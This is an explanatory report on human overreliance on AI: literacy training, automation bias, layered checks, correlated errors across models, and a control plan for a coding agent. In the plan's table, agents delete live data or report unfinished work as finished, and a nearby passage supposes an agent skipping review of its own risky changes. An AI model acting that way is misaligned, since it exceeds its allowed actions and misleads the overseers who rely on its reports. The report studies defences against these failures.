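A short lesson can lead people to reject more right answers without clearly helping them catch wrong ones. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes an experiment with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Each student worked on eight maths puzzles that came with ChatGPT recommendations, half of which were wrong. Before starting, 19 students spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it, while the other 17 read only a general introduction.

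| | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 48.7% | 36.8% |
| Introduction only | 55.9% | 19.1% |

Only the difference in the last column was statistically significant. Overall, students who read the full text made the right decision about ChatGPT's advice 57.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others. Those who read it still felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely. The experiment had too few students to rule out that the text prevented some errors.

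Rejecting bad advice also did little to improve the students' results. Across both groups, they rejected 69 wrong recommendations but solved only 22 of those puzzles (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. To solve more, they needed to know more mathematics rather than more about ChatGPT.

TRR 318, a German research centre, describes a similar result from Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. They had people classify images with AI advice that got worse over time. Encouraging them to distrust the advice didn't improve their performance and tended to reduce it.

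Training can also raise confidence without evidence of better judgement. In *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026), students' confidence in detecting hallucinations rose by 1.20 points on a five-point scale, the largest gain among eight skills. That rating doesn't measure how many hallucinations they would detect. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

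### Practice with failures

Practice has changed behaviour more clearly. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils at a French middle school, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop where they judged a model's answers and improved weak prompts. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot, using either their own prompts or ones the researchers suggested. Some of the suggested prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of these weak prompts, while the other pupils accepted 66.7%. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others.

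Pupils who took the workshop gave only modestly better final answers, scoring an average of 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3 for the other group. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers also didn't test whether pupils checked facts against other sources. Pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI, including how well they said they knew its limits, had almost no relation to their scores (r = 0.01). This is a good reason to doubt course evaluations that rely on self-reports.

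People can also learn to prompt a model so that it copies their mistakes less closely, but their final answers may not improve. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people complete survival-ranking tasks, first alone and then with GPT-4o. All watched a video that mentioned models' tendency to agree with users. Then 32 learned techniques to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, while the other 28 learned general prompting. Training in these techniques made the model much less likely to repeat a user's wrong item at the same rank. But it didn't reduce how often wrong items carried over into the model's advice, and it didn't significantly improve people's final rankings.

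Another approach is to teach people which subjects a particular model gets wrong. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people when they would use a model to answer a set of questions, then taught them its strengths and weaknesses and asked again. Eighteen became better at predicting its errors. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied the lessons to questions that didn't fit. The questions were the same both times and there was no untrained group, so repetition may explain part of the gain. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, similar teaching didn't make people more accurate at answering questions with a language model's help.

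Lessons about a particular model also go out of date. On a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five types that GPT-3.5 got wrong at least a third of the time, but only one that GPT-4o got wrong that often. That type accounted for 11% of GPT-4o's errors, so a warning about it would not cover the rest.

Older research on industrial automation suggests that people mainly learn to catch the kind of failure they have experienced. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 people run a simulated plant with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that the system missed, while others only heard that it might fail. Those who experienced misses became less complacent about the alarms and made fewer errors of omission, such as overlooking a fault the system hadn't reported.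 But the experience had no effect on how often people followed a wrong diagnosis.

By analogy, a security engineer who has seen an assistant miss vulnerabilities might search the code more carefully but still install a package the assistant invented. The experiment is weak evidence for how large such effects would be, because its participants monitored a plant and didn't read fluent explanations. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, although they might reduce it.

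### Physicians with 20 hours of training

Longer training doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice either. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan, which ran from June to August 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

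*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or their usual references, and about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for 22 of the physicians and left the recommendations unchanged for the other 22.

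| | No planted errors | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, the reasoning score on those three was about 28 points lower.

The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it. The trained physicians lost 14 points. If untrained physicians would have lost 25, the training prevented almost half the harm, but if they would also have lost 14, it prevented none. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign both the training and the errors, which would take four groups.

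Training physicians to avoid the model could do more harm than good. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without one. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could use it, so the physicians probably missed or rejected some good advice. Interface design may also help after training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, trained physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they saw accuracy ratings for the model's recommendations.

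### How reliance can erode the skill to check

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which subject expertise only partly protected people from wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

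People build expertise partly by doing the work themselves, so relying on a model may keep them from learning to check its output. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with programmers learning Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. According to Anthropic's account of the experiment, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who already used Python regularly. Some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code, and the others worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

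The group with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the group without it. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill a reviewer needs to find out why code is wrong. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The results varied with how people used the assistant. Seven participants who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Four who had it write all their code averaged 39%, and four who relied on it to fix or verify their code averaged 24%. These groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the approach may not have caused the difference.

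The quiz came shortly after the task, so it measured what people failed to learn, not the loss of an existing skill. Other results are mixed. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations among 211 participants, and most of the gain remained after a week. People who asked for explanations gained the most, while those who used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. In other trials totaling 1,222 participants, AI help harmed later unaided performance, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

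The danger for a company is that its junior staff never become good reviewers. At the rates Dissanayake and colleagues found, a developer who remains a beginner would let through 83 of every 100 silent errors, compared with 61 for one who reaches intermediate level.

### Phishing training as a comparison

Companies have trained staff to recognise phishing emails for much longer than they have trained them to check AI output. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten simulated phishing campaigns run over eight months with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Employees in the training groups received a lesson when they fell for a simulated email. On average, their failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of employees without this training. How recently someone had completed the annual security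 course made no measurable difference.

The content of the email affected click rates far more than the training did. About 2% of recipients clicked a link to update their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked one about a supposed change to the vacation policy. Most people spent no more than a minute on the lesson, so the training's small effect may partly reflect how little of it they read.

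Catching a phishing email and catching a model's error both require busy people to notice a rare bad item among many good ones. The study therefore gives reason to doubt short annual courses on AI, especially as it measured behaviour during ordinary work. It is weaker evidence about longer practice in a person's own field. The situations also differ because people can often ignore a suspicious email, but they asked for the model's answer and usually need one.

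### The AI literacy duty in EU law

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. In its original form, it requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have "a sufficient level of AI literacy". These measures must take account of people's knowledge and experience and of how the organisation uses the system. Unlike Article 14, Article 4 also covers systems that aren't high-risk, including office chatbots.

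In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that the Commission and member states encourage AI literacy. The proposal was in the same package as the delay to Article 14, so companies should check the current wording before relying on advice from 2025.

Neither the original text nor the Commission's proposal sets a minimum number of hours or a pass mark. The Commission said in its guidance on the original duty that companies don't have to measure employees' knowledge of AI. A company could therefore keep a complete record of its courses without finding out whether staff catch more errors.

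### Training that a company can test

Planted errors can test training as well as interface design, but the company also has to tell people what they missed. Jones, Wong and colleagues had people discuss five reasoning questions with a model in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In one experiment, the model argued for either the right answer to all of the first four questions or the wrong answer to all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the participant had given with high confidence. The table shows how often people gave up their correct answer.

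| | Model right on the first four | Model wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| People received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

People learned to distrust a model that had been wrong four times in a row only when they received feedback. With feedback, however, those who had seen only correct answers were the easiest to mislead, so training exercises in which the model is always right could increase overreliance. The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible, so people may be misled less often in ordinary use.

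A trainer could plant a security flaw in one of five AI-written code changes, give all five to reviewers, and then show them whether they missed the flaw or rejected any correct code. Later tests need different flaws, because reviewers who find the same one again may only be remembering it. The trainer also has to keep the planted flaws out of the real product.

The company should test people before the course, soon afterwards and some months later. If it trains a randomly chosen half of the staff first, it can separate the effect of the course from the effect of repeating the test. Suppose untrained reviewers catch 30% of planted errors and trained ones catch 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company would need results for about 160 planted errors in each group, or more if each person reviews several. It should also repeat the test whenever it changes models, because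 staff who can catch the old model's errors may not recognise the new one's.

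## Do several measures together work better than one?

In layered mitigation, or defence in depth, a company uses several measures at once, such as scanners, better interfaces, warnings and training, so that an error does harm only if it gets past all of them.

The best-known image of layered defences comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared them to a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Every slice has holes, but a hole in one usually sits in front of solid cheese in the next. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes come from mistakes by the people on duty, and others from earlier decisions, such as setting a tight schedule. One such decision can open holes in several slices.

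### What three checks can achieve on paper

Suppose that two scanners and a human reviewer check AI-written code containing 1,000 errors, and each misses 20% of them. If their misses are independent, the share of errors that gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, which is eight errors.

Now suppose that none of the checks can detect 100 of the errors, perhaps including the one in the password code whose response time revealed usernames. Each check still misses 200 errors, made up of these 100 and one in nine of the other 900, so testing the checks one at a time would still show a 20% miss rate. But together the three now let through about 101 errors, or 10.1%.

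Reviewers may also check less carefully when they know scanners have already run. If the reviewer's miss rate rises from 20% to 60%, the share of flaws that get past every check becomes 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 2.4%.

| | Errors left after one scanner | After two scanners | After the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| No check can detect 100 of the errors | 200 | 111 | 101 |
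| The reviewer relaxes | 200 | 40 | 24 |
| Both problems occur | 200 | 111 | 106 |

A fourth check with the same blind spot would reduce the 101 errors only to about 100. A check that was no better overall but could detect half of the hidden errors would remove about 50. So when layers share a blind spot, adding a different kind of check helps much more than adding another of the same kind.

In this example, the reviewer's relaxing does less damage than the shared blind spot because the scanners are fairly good. With a poor scanner, it can let more errors through than if the reviewer worked alone. If a single scanner misses half of all errors and adding it raises the reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 60%, then 30% of errors get through, compared with 20% for the reviewer alone. Adding a scanner helps only if its miss rate multiplied by the reviewer's new miss rate is lower than the reviewer's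 original miss rate.

When scanners catch most errors first, reviewers may miss a larger share of the rest, even if they try just as hard. The visual search experiments described earlier showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If one change in ten contains an error and two scanners stop 96% of those, the reviewer sees an error in about one change in 250.

### Programs that failed together

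When one cause makes several layers miss the same error, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The classic evidence for such failures comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. This method can be highly reliable only if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a small anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked separately from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

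Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which they had already corrected with the help of an earlier experiment. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes while leaving the common ones. The last check in a chain may face the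 same difficulty, because the errors that reach it are the ones that were hard for the earlier checks to catch.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Later experiments also found shared failures, though the amount varied. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop the software would do little to prevent shared failures.

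In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five agent systems running 23 models wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 versions passed the first 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Using different languages and agents from different companies did not prevent these shared failures. The researchers traced many of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

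Majority voting still cut failures by about two thirds. Single versions failed 387 times on average, while groups of three averaged 131 failures, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure. The independence calculation therefore greatly overstated the benefit, but the actual reduction is useful when an extra version is easy to add.

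An ambiguous request can weaken a company's checks in the same way. Suppose a manager asks an agent for a page that displays student records but doesn't say who may see which record. The agent writes a page that shows any record to anyone. If a second agent writes tests from the same request, they will probably cover the display and leave out the permissions. A reviewer who compares the code with the request will find that they match.

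A company also can't easily prove that its layers are independent. Three independent checks that each miss one error in 1,000 would together miss one in a billion, but nobody can plant a billion errors to confirm that rate. Butler and Finelli make this argument about software that lives depend on in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They add that subjective arguments are too weak to justify assuming independence.

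### Language models that make the same mistake

Using one company's model to check another's may not prevent shared errors. In one of the comparisons in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% of the time.

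Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, a second model will become a less independent check as models improve, although it will also make fewer mistakes.

The 60% figure applies only to questions that both models get wrong, so it isn't the share of the first model's errors that the second one misses. Suppose the first model gets 100 questions wrong and the second gets 50 of those wrong too. At a match rate of 60%, the two agree on 30 wrong answers, which pass the check, and disagree on the other 70 questions. If the models picked their wrong answers at random, about 17 would have passed. The second model is still useful in this example, but somebody has to find the right answer whenever the two disagree.

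The researchers also had one model mark another's answers. The marking model accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it scored models less accurate than itself too highly, especially those from the same company. A company that measures its agent's error rate this way could underestimate it, so it should mark a sample by hand.

Adding many more models doesn't fully remove the problem. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong. On some of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer. The models are now old, and a few of the official answers may be wrong.

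A second model might have exposed many of the invented package names in the 2024 tests by Spracklen and colleagues, because most of them appeared in only one model's output. But it would be least likely to help with the 104 names that all five models Churilov tested in 2026 invented.

### People who rely on the other layer

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how much people relax when a machine is also monitoring events. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. These students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always right.

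The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aid and the student therefore both missed about 2.4 events in 100. Students working alone would have missed about 3 in 100 if their rate on these six held for all events, so the extra layer hardly reduced the number of missed events.

The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 events on average, compared with 83.7 for the others. But it also introduced a new kind of error. On six other events it gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. These effects may differ in size for professionals, who have more experience and more to lose.

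Adding a second person, a common safeguard, may do little to reduce automation bias. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely as individuals to overlook events that the automation had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Two reviewers who read the same AI summary before looking at the code could have the same weakness, since both start from the same suggestion. It would probably be better for one of them to examine the code before reading the summary.

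In each of two experiments, training reduced only one kind of error. People who had learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but overlooked just as many unannounced events. In the plant experiment by Bahner and colleagues, people who had experienced missed alarms overlooked fewer faults but followed wrong diagnoses as often as before. Teaching people about the bias and letting them practice with failures might therefore complement each other, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to establish that.

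### What happened when researchers combined measures

Spracklen and colleagues directly compared single and combined measures, which few studies have done. They tested ways to reduce invented package names in two small open models, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B. With retrieval, the model received five statements about which packages suit the question. With self-checking, the model judged whether the packages it had suggested existed and tried again up to five times. Fine-tuning retrained the model on earlier answers that contained only real packages. The last row shows what the combination would have achieved if each measure had removed the same share of errors as it did alone.

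| Measure | DeepSeek Coder: invented names | CodeLlama: invented names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |
| All three, if their effects had multiplied | 1.6% | 5.1% |

Combining all three measures worked best for both models, but it removed only about a tenth of the invented package names that were left after fine-tuning alone. All three act on the same model, so some names probably remained despite all of them. Self-checking did almost nothing for CodeLlama, which tended to classify any package name as valid.

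Fine-tuning also made the models worse at programming. On a standard set of exercises, DeepSeek's share of correct solutions fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. The figures from Liu and colleagues, given earlier, show a similar drop from a higher starting score. A developer using the retrained DeepSeek would see far fewer invented packages but would have to fix or discard much more code. Spracklen and colleagues suggest retrieval and self-checking as alternatives that avoid this loss of code quality, but they did not report results for combining the two without fine-tuning.

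Choosing the right measure for each job may achieve more than combining several. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* tested seven defences, and none was best everywhere. In JavaScript, where retrieval did harm, the most dependable defence was "nudging", in which a second small model supplies the next words whenever the first model's confidence is low. Based on the paper's figures, using nudging for JavaScript and retrieval for the other three languages would have lowered the average rate of invented package names from 18.1% with retrieval alone to about 13.7%. That estimate is somewhat optimistic because it relies on choosing the defence for each language after seeing the results.

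Combining interface measures can even do harm. In the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, adding explanations undid most of the protection that sources gave against wrong answers. Training and interface design may work better together, since physicians with AI training did better when they also saw accuracy ratings for a model's recommendations. But every physician in that trial had the training, so it couldn't show how much of the benefit depended on being trained.

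No experiment appears to have tested technical, user-facing, communication and education measures together. Testing every combination of the four would take 16 groups of people. Each measure would be present in eight groups, so researchers could estimate its average effect efficiently, but they would need many more participants to find out which measures strengthen or weaken each other. For now, claims about the combined effect of all four rest on reasoning and on studies of one or two measures at a time.

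### Several layers or one strong barrier?

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measures aimed at the model, the system and the user complement each other. They draw on research that treats reliance as a choice based on the user's judgements of how likely the model is to be right, how likely they are to be right without it, and how much a mistake would matter. Wording that expresses doubt mainly affects how users judge the model. Experience with the task affects how they judge their own ability, and a prompt that shows the consequences of an action can affect how they judge the stakes. A measure that corrects only one of these judgements may leave a user relying too much on the model because another is wrong.

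The opposing view is that one strong barrier works better than many weak ones. An approved list that lets through 1% of malicious packages would do much better than three checks that each miss 20% and share the 10% blind spot, and nearly as well as three fully independent ones. A single list is also easier to test and maintain than several checks. Liu and colleagues' results with PackMonitor show how effective one well-placed check can be against invented names.

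Spracklen and colleagues call even a curated list of known-good packages blunt and reactive, because somebody has to keep verifying and updating it. In *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* (Communications of the ACM), Spracklen recommends combining curated lists with retrieval and fine-tuning. But if a company enforces its list when packages are installed, retrieval and fine-tuning add little security against invented names. They mainly reduce the time developers waste on packages they can't install.

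A single barrier is easiest to justify where software can check for an error exactly, as it can by comparing packages against an approved list. But that list does not catch a database command open to SQL injection, so a company that relied on it alone would have strong protection, but only against one kind of error. Errors that take judgement to detect still need several different checks.

OWASP's 2026 advice to build systems that stay safe even when the model is fooled assumes that some errors will pass every check. The earlier calculation supports this advice. When three checks share a blind spot and let 101 errors through, adding a fourth similar check reduces the expected harm by about 1%. Tighter permissions that halve the average damage per error would reduce the expected harm by 50%, regardless of why the checks failed. But permissions limit only what software does, and they need their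 own tests, because a leftover password can give an agent more access than anyone intended.

### Do institutions matter more than design?

Some people think that better models and interfaces will achieve little, because overreliance comes from how organisations and societies work. A developer with an hour to review twenty changes will skip some, however good the interface is. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe automation bias as a problem for organisations as well as individuals, and warn that it can erode a person's ability to control a system.

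Incentives can matter, as they did in Shaw and Nave's experiment with feedback and payment for correct answers. But telling employees they are responsible may not make them feel responsible. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied airline pilots in simulated flights with automation failures, and found that making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly improve it. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, whether or not the experiment had made them accountable. Those pilots may have been more careful to begin with, so the result doesn't show how to make others feel accountable.

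Ibrahim and colleagues agree that regulation and social resilience are critical, but reasonably argue that both are limited without technical work. A regulator can't enforce a rule against overreliance without a way to measure it, and training achieves less when the product's design encourages people to accept its answers.

Managers' decisions still deserve special attention because they affect every layer that depends on people. The same release deadline can lead the developer to accept code unread, the reviewer to skim it and the approver to approve it without checking. Deadline pressure is a shared cause of the kind Reason described, and buying another scanner doesn't remove it.

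### What extra layers cost

Every check also rejects some correct outputs. The table shows a hypothetical case in which 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and each check independently misses 20% of the wrong outputs and rejects 5% of the correct ones.

| Number of checks | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected for each further error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 45 | 0.6 |
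| Two | 4 | 88 | 2.7 |
| Three | 0.8 | 128 | 12.7 |

The third check stops about three more errors but also rejects about 41 more correct outputs. With the shared blind spot, it would stop only one more error. Adding the check can still be worthwhile if an error could expose every customer's records, but not if an error would only misalign a button.

A measure can also reduce errors by making the tool less useful. In the comparison of package defences, the models named about 80,000 Python packages without a defence and fewer than 18,000 with nudging. A lower rate of invented names is less impressive if the model also stops recommending packages that would have helped. The researchers therefore scored usefulness separately. Making the model choose its most likely next piece of text gave the best balance between usefulness and fewer invented names, although retrieval prevented more of them.

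Delay also creates security risks. If an agent writes a fix for a vulnerability that attackers are already using, each day spent checking the fix leaves customers exposed for another day. Slow checks also tempt developers to bypass them, as slow package approvals do.

A company can limit the time spent on checks by matching the number of checks to the possible harm. Suppose it makes 1,000 changes a month and a full review takes half an hour. Reviewing everything would take 500 hours, but if only 10% of changes affect logins, payments or personal data, reviewing those would take 50. Software should sort the changes by which files they touch, because if the agent rated the risk of its own work, the same misunderstanding could lead it to introduce a flaw and to skip the review.

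### A company adopts a coding agent

Suppose a company with 40 developers makes student-records software for schools and wants to use a coding agent. It could start with Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a 2025 technical report by Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil. Under the framework, a product team identifies what mistakes the AI makes, how often it makes them and how hard they are to detect. The team then considers what harm would follow if users accepted those mistakes, and which users are most at risk, such as people new to the task.

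Microsoft also recommends imagining the headline that would follow a failure. For this company, it might be "Pupils' records exposed by unchecked AI code", which suggests that permissions deserve more attention than page layout.

The framework then sets three design goals. Users should have a realistic idea of what the AI can do, receive a signal when they need to check its output, and find checking easy. Microsoft wrote the framework for products whose answers come from a reliable source, such as a database, so an agent that runs commands needs additional controls. Microsoft warns that many measures against overreliance can backfire and asks teams to test them with users. For checking aids such as sources and explanations, it suggests measuring accuracy, time taken and satisfaction.

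In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a broader, voluntary guide, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), which covers 12 risks. Four are especially relevant here: false output (termed confabulation in the guide), information security, third-party components, and the way people and AI work together. The last includes both overreliance and unjustified aversion to AI, so a company that follows the guide should also check whether its staff reject correct output.

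NIST groups its suggested actions under "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage". Assigning responsibility for each layer belongs under "govern", and testing the layers belongs under "measure". According to Invicti, the 2026 OWASP list has an appendix that links each of its ten risks to NIST AI 600-1 and eight other frameworks, so companies don't have to match them by hand.

The company's plan could look like this. It is an illustration based on the evidence above, and neither framework prescribes these exact layers.

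| Error | Layer meant to stop it | Who runs it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent installs an invented or malicious package | Private registry with approved packages in fixed versions | Security team | Have the agent request a harmless package that isn't on the list |
| Code joins a visitor's text to a database command | Scanner that checks every change | Development tools team | Submit this flaw to a test project |
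| One pupil can open another pupil's record | Security tests based on written rules about who may see what | Product team | Remove a permission check from a test copy and see whether a test fails |
| Code has a flaw that no rule or test covers | Review by a programmer who has practised on planted flaws | Team leads | Plant new kinds of flaw and count how many reviewers catch |
| A developer approves a dangerous command | Prompt that shows the affected system and whether the action is reversible | Development tools team | Plant dangerous requests in test sessions and count refusals |
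| The agent deletes live data | Account that can't change live data, and backups the agent can't reach | Infrastructure team | Attempt a deletion on a copy, then time the recovery |
| The agent reports unfinished work as finished | Program that compares the report with the actual state of the servers | Operations team | Block access to two test servers during an update |
| Staff give the agent work it shouldn't do | Short notice, shown at the start of a task, listing what is off limits | Security team | Give staff a mix of tasks and count wrong choices in both directions |
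| A check rejects correct code | Quick appeal to a second reviewer | Engineering manager | Include correct changes in every test and record the delay |

The registry and the restricted account should come first, because they work even when nobody spots the error and take little extra work as the agent writes more code. The notice is easy to add, but the evidence on warnings gives little reason to depend on it. Reviewers should spend most of their time on code that could expose pupils' data, since scanners and tests are worst at catching flaws that depend on what the program is for.

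The company should also send planted flaws through the whole chain, because testing each measure separately would not reveal a shared blind spot. Suppose it plants 50 flaws and the scanner catches 30. In earlier tests without a scanner, reviewers missed 30% of planted flaws, so they should miss about 6 of the remaining 20, but they miss 12.

Either the flaws that got past the scanner are also hard for people to find, or the reviewers were less careful because the scanner ran first. To find out, the company can give the same 20 flaws to other reviewers and tell them, truthfully, that no scanner has checked that copy of the code. If they also miss about 12, the company needs a different kind of check or more practice with those flaws. If they miss only about 6, the scanner has made the first group less careful, and it would be better to tell reviewers which kinds of flaw the scanner can't detect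 and keep planting flaws in their ordinary work. With only 20 flaws, chance could account for part of the difference, so the company should repeat the test before making any expensive changes.
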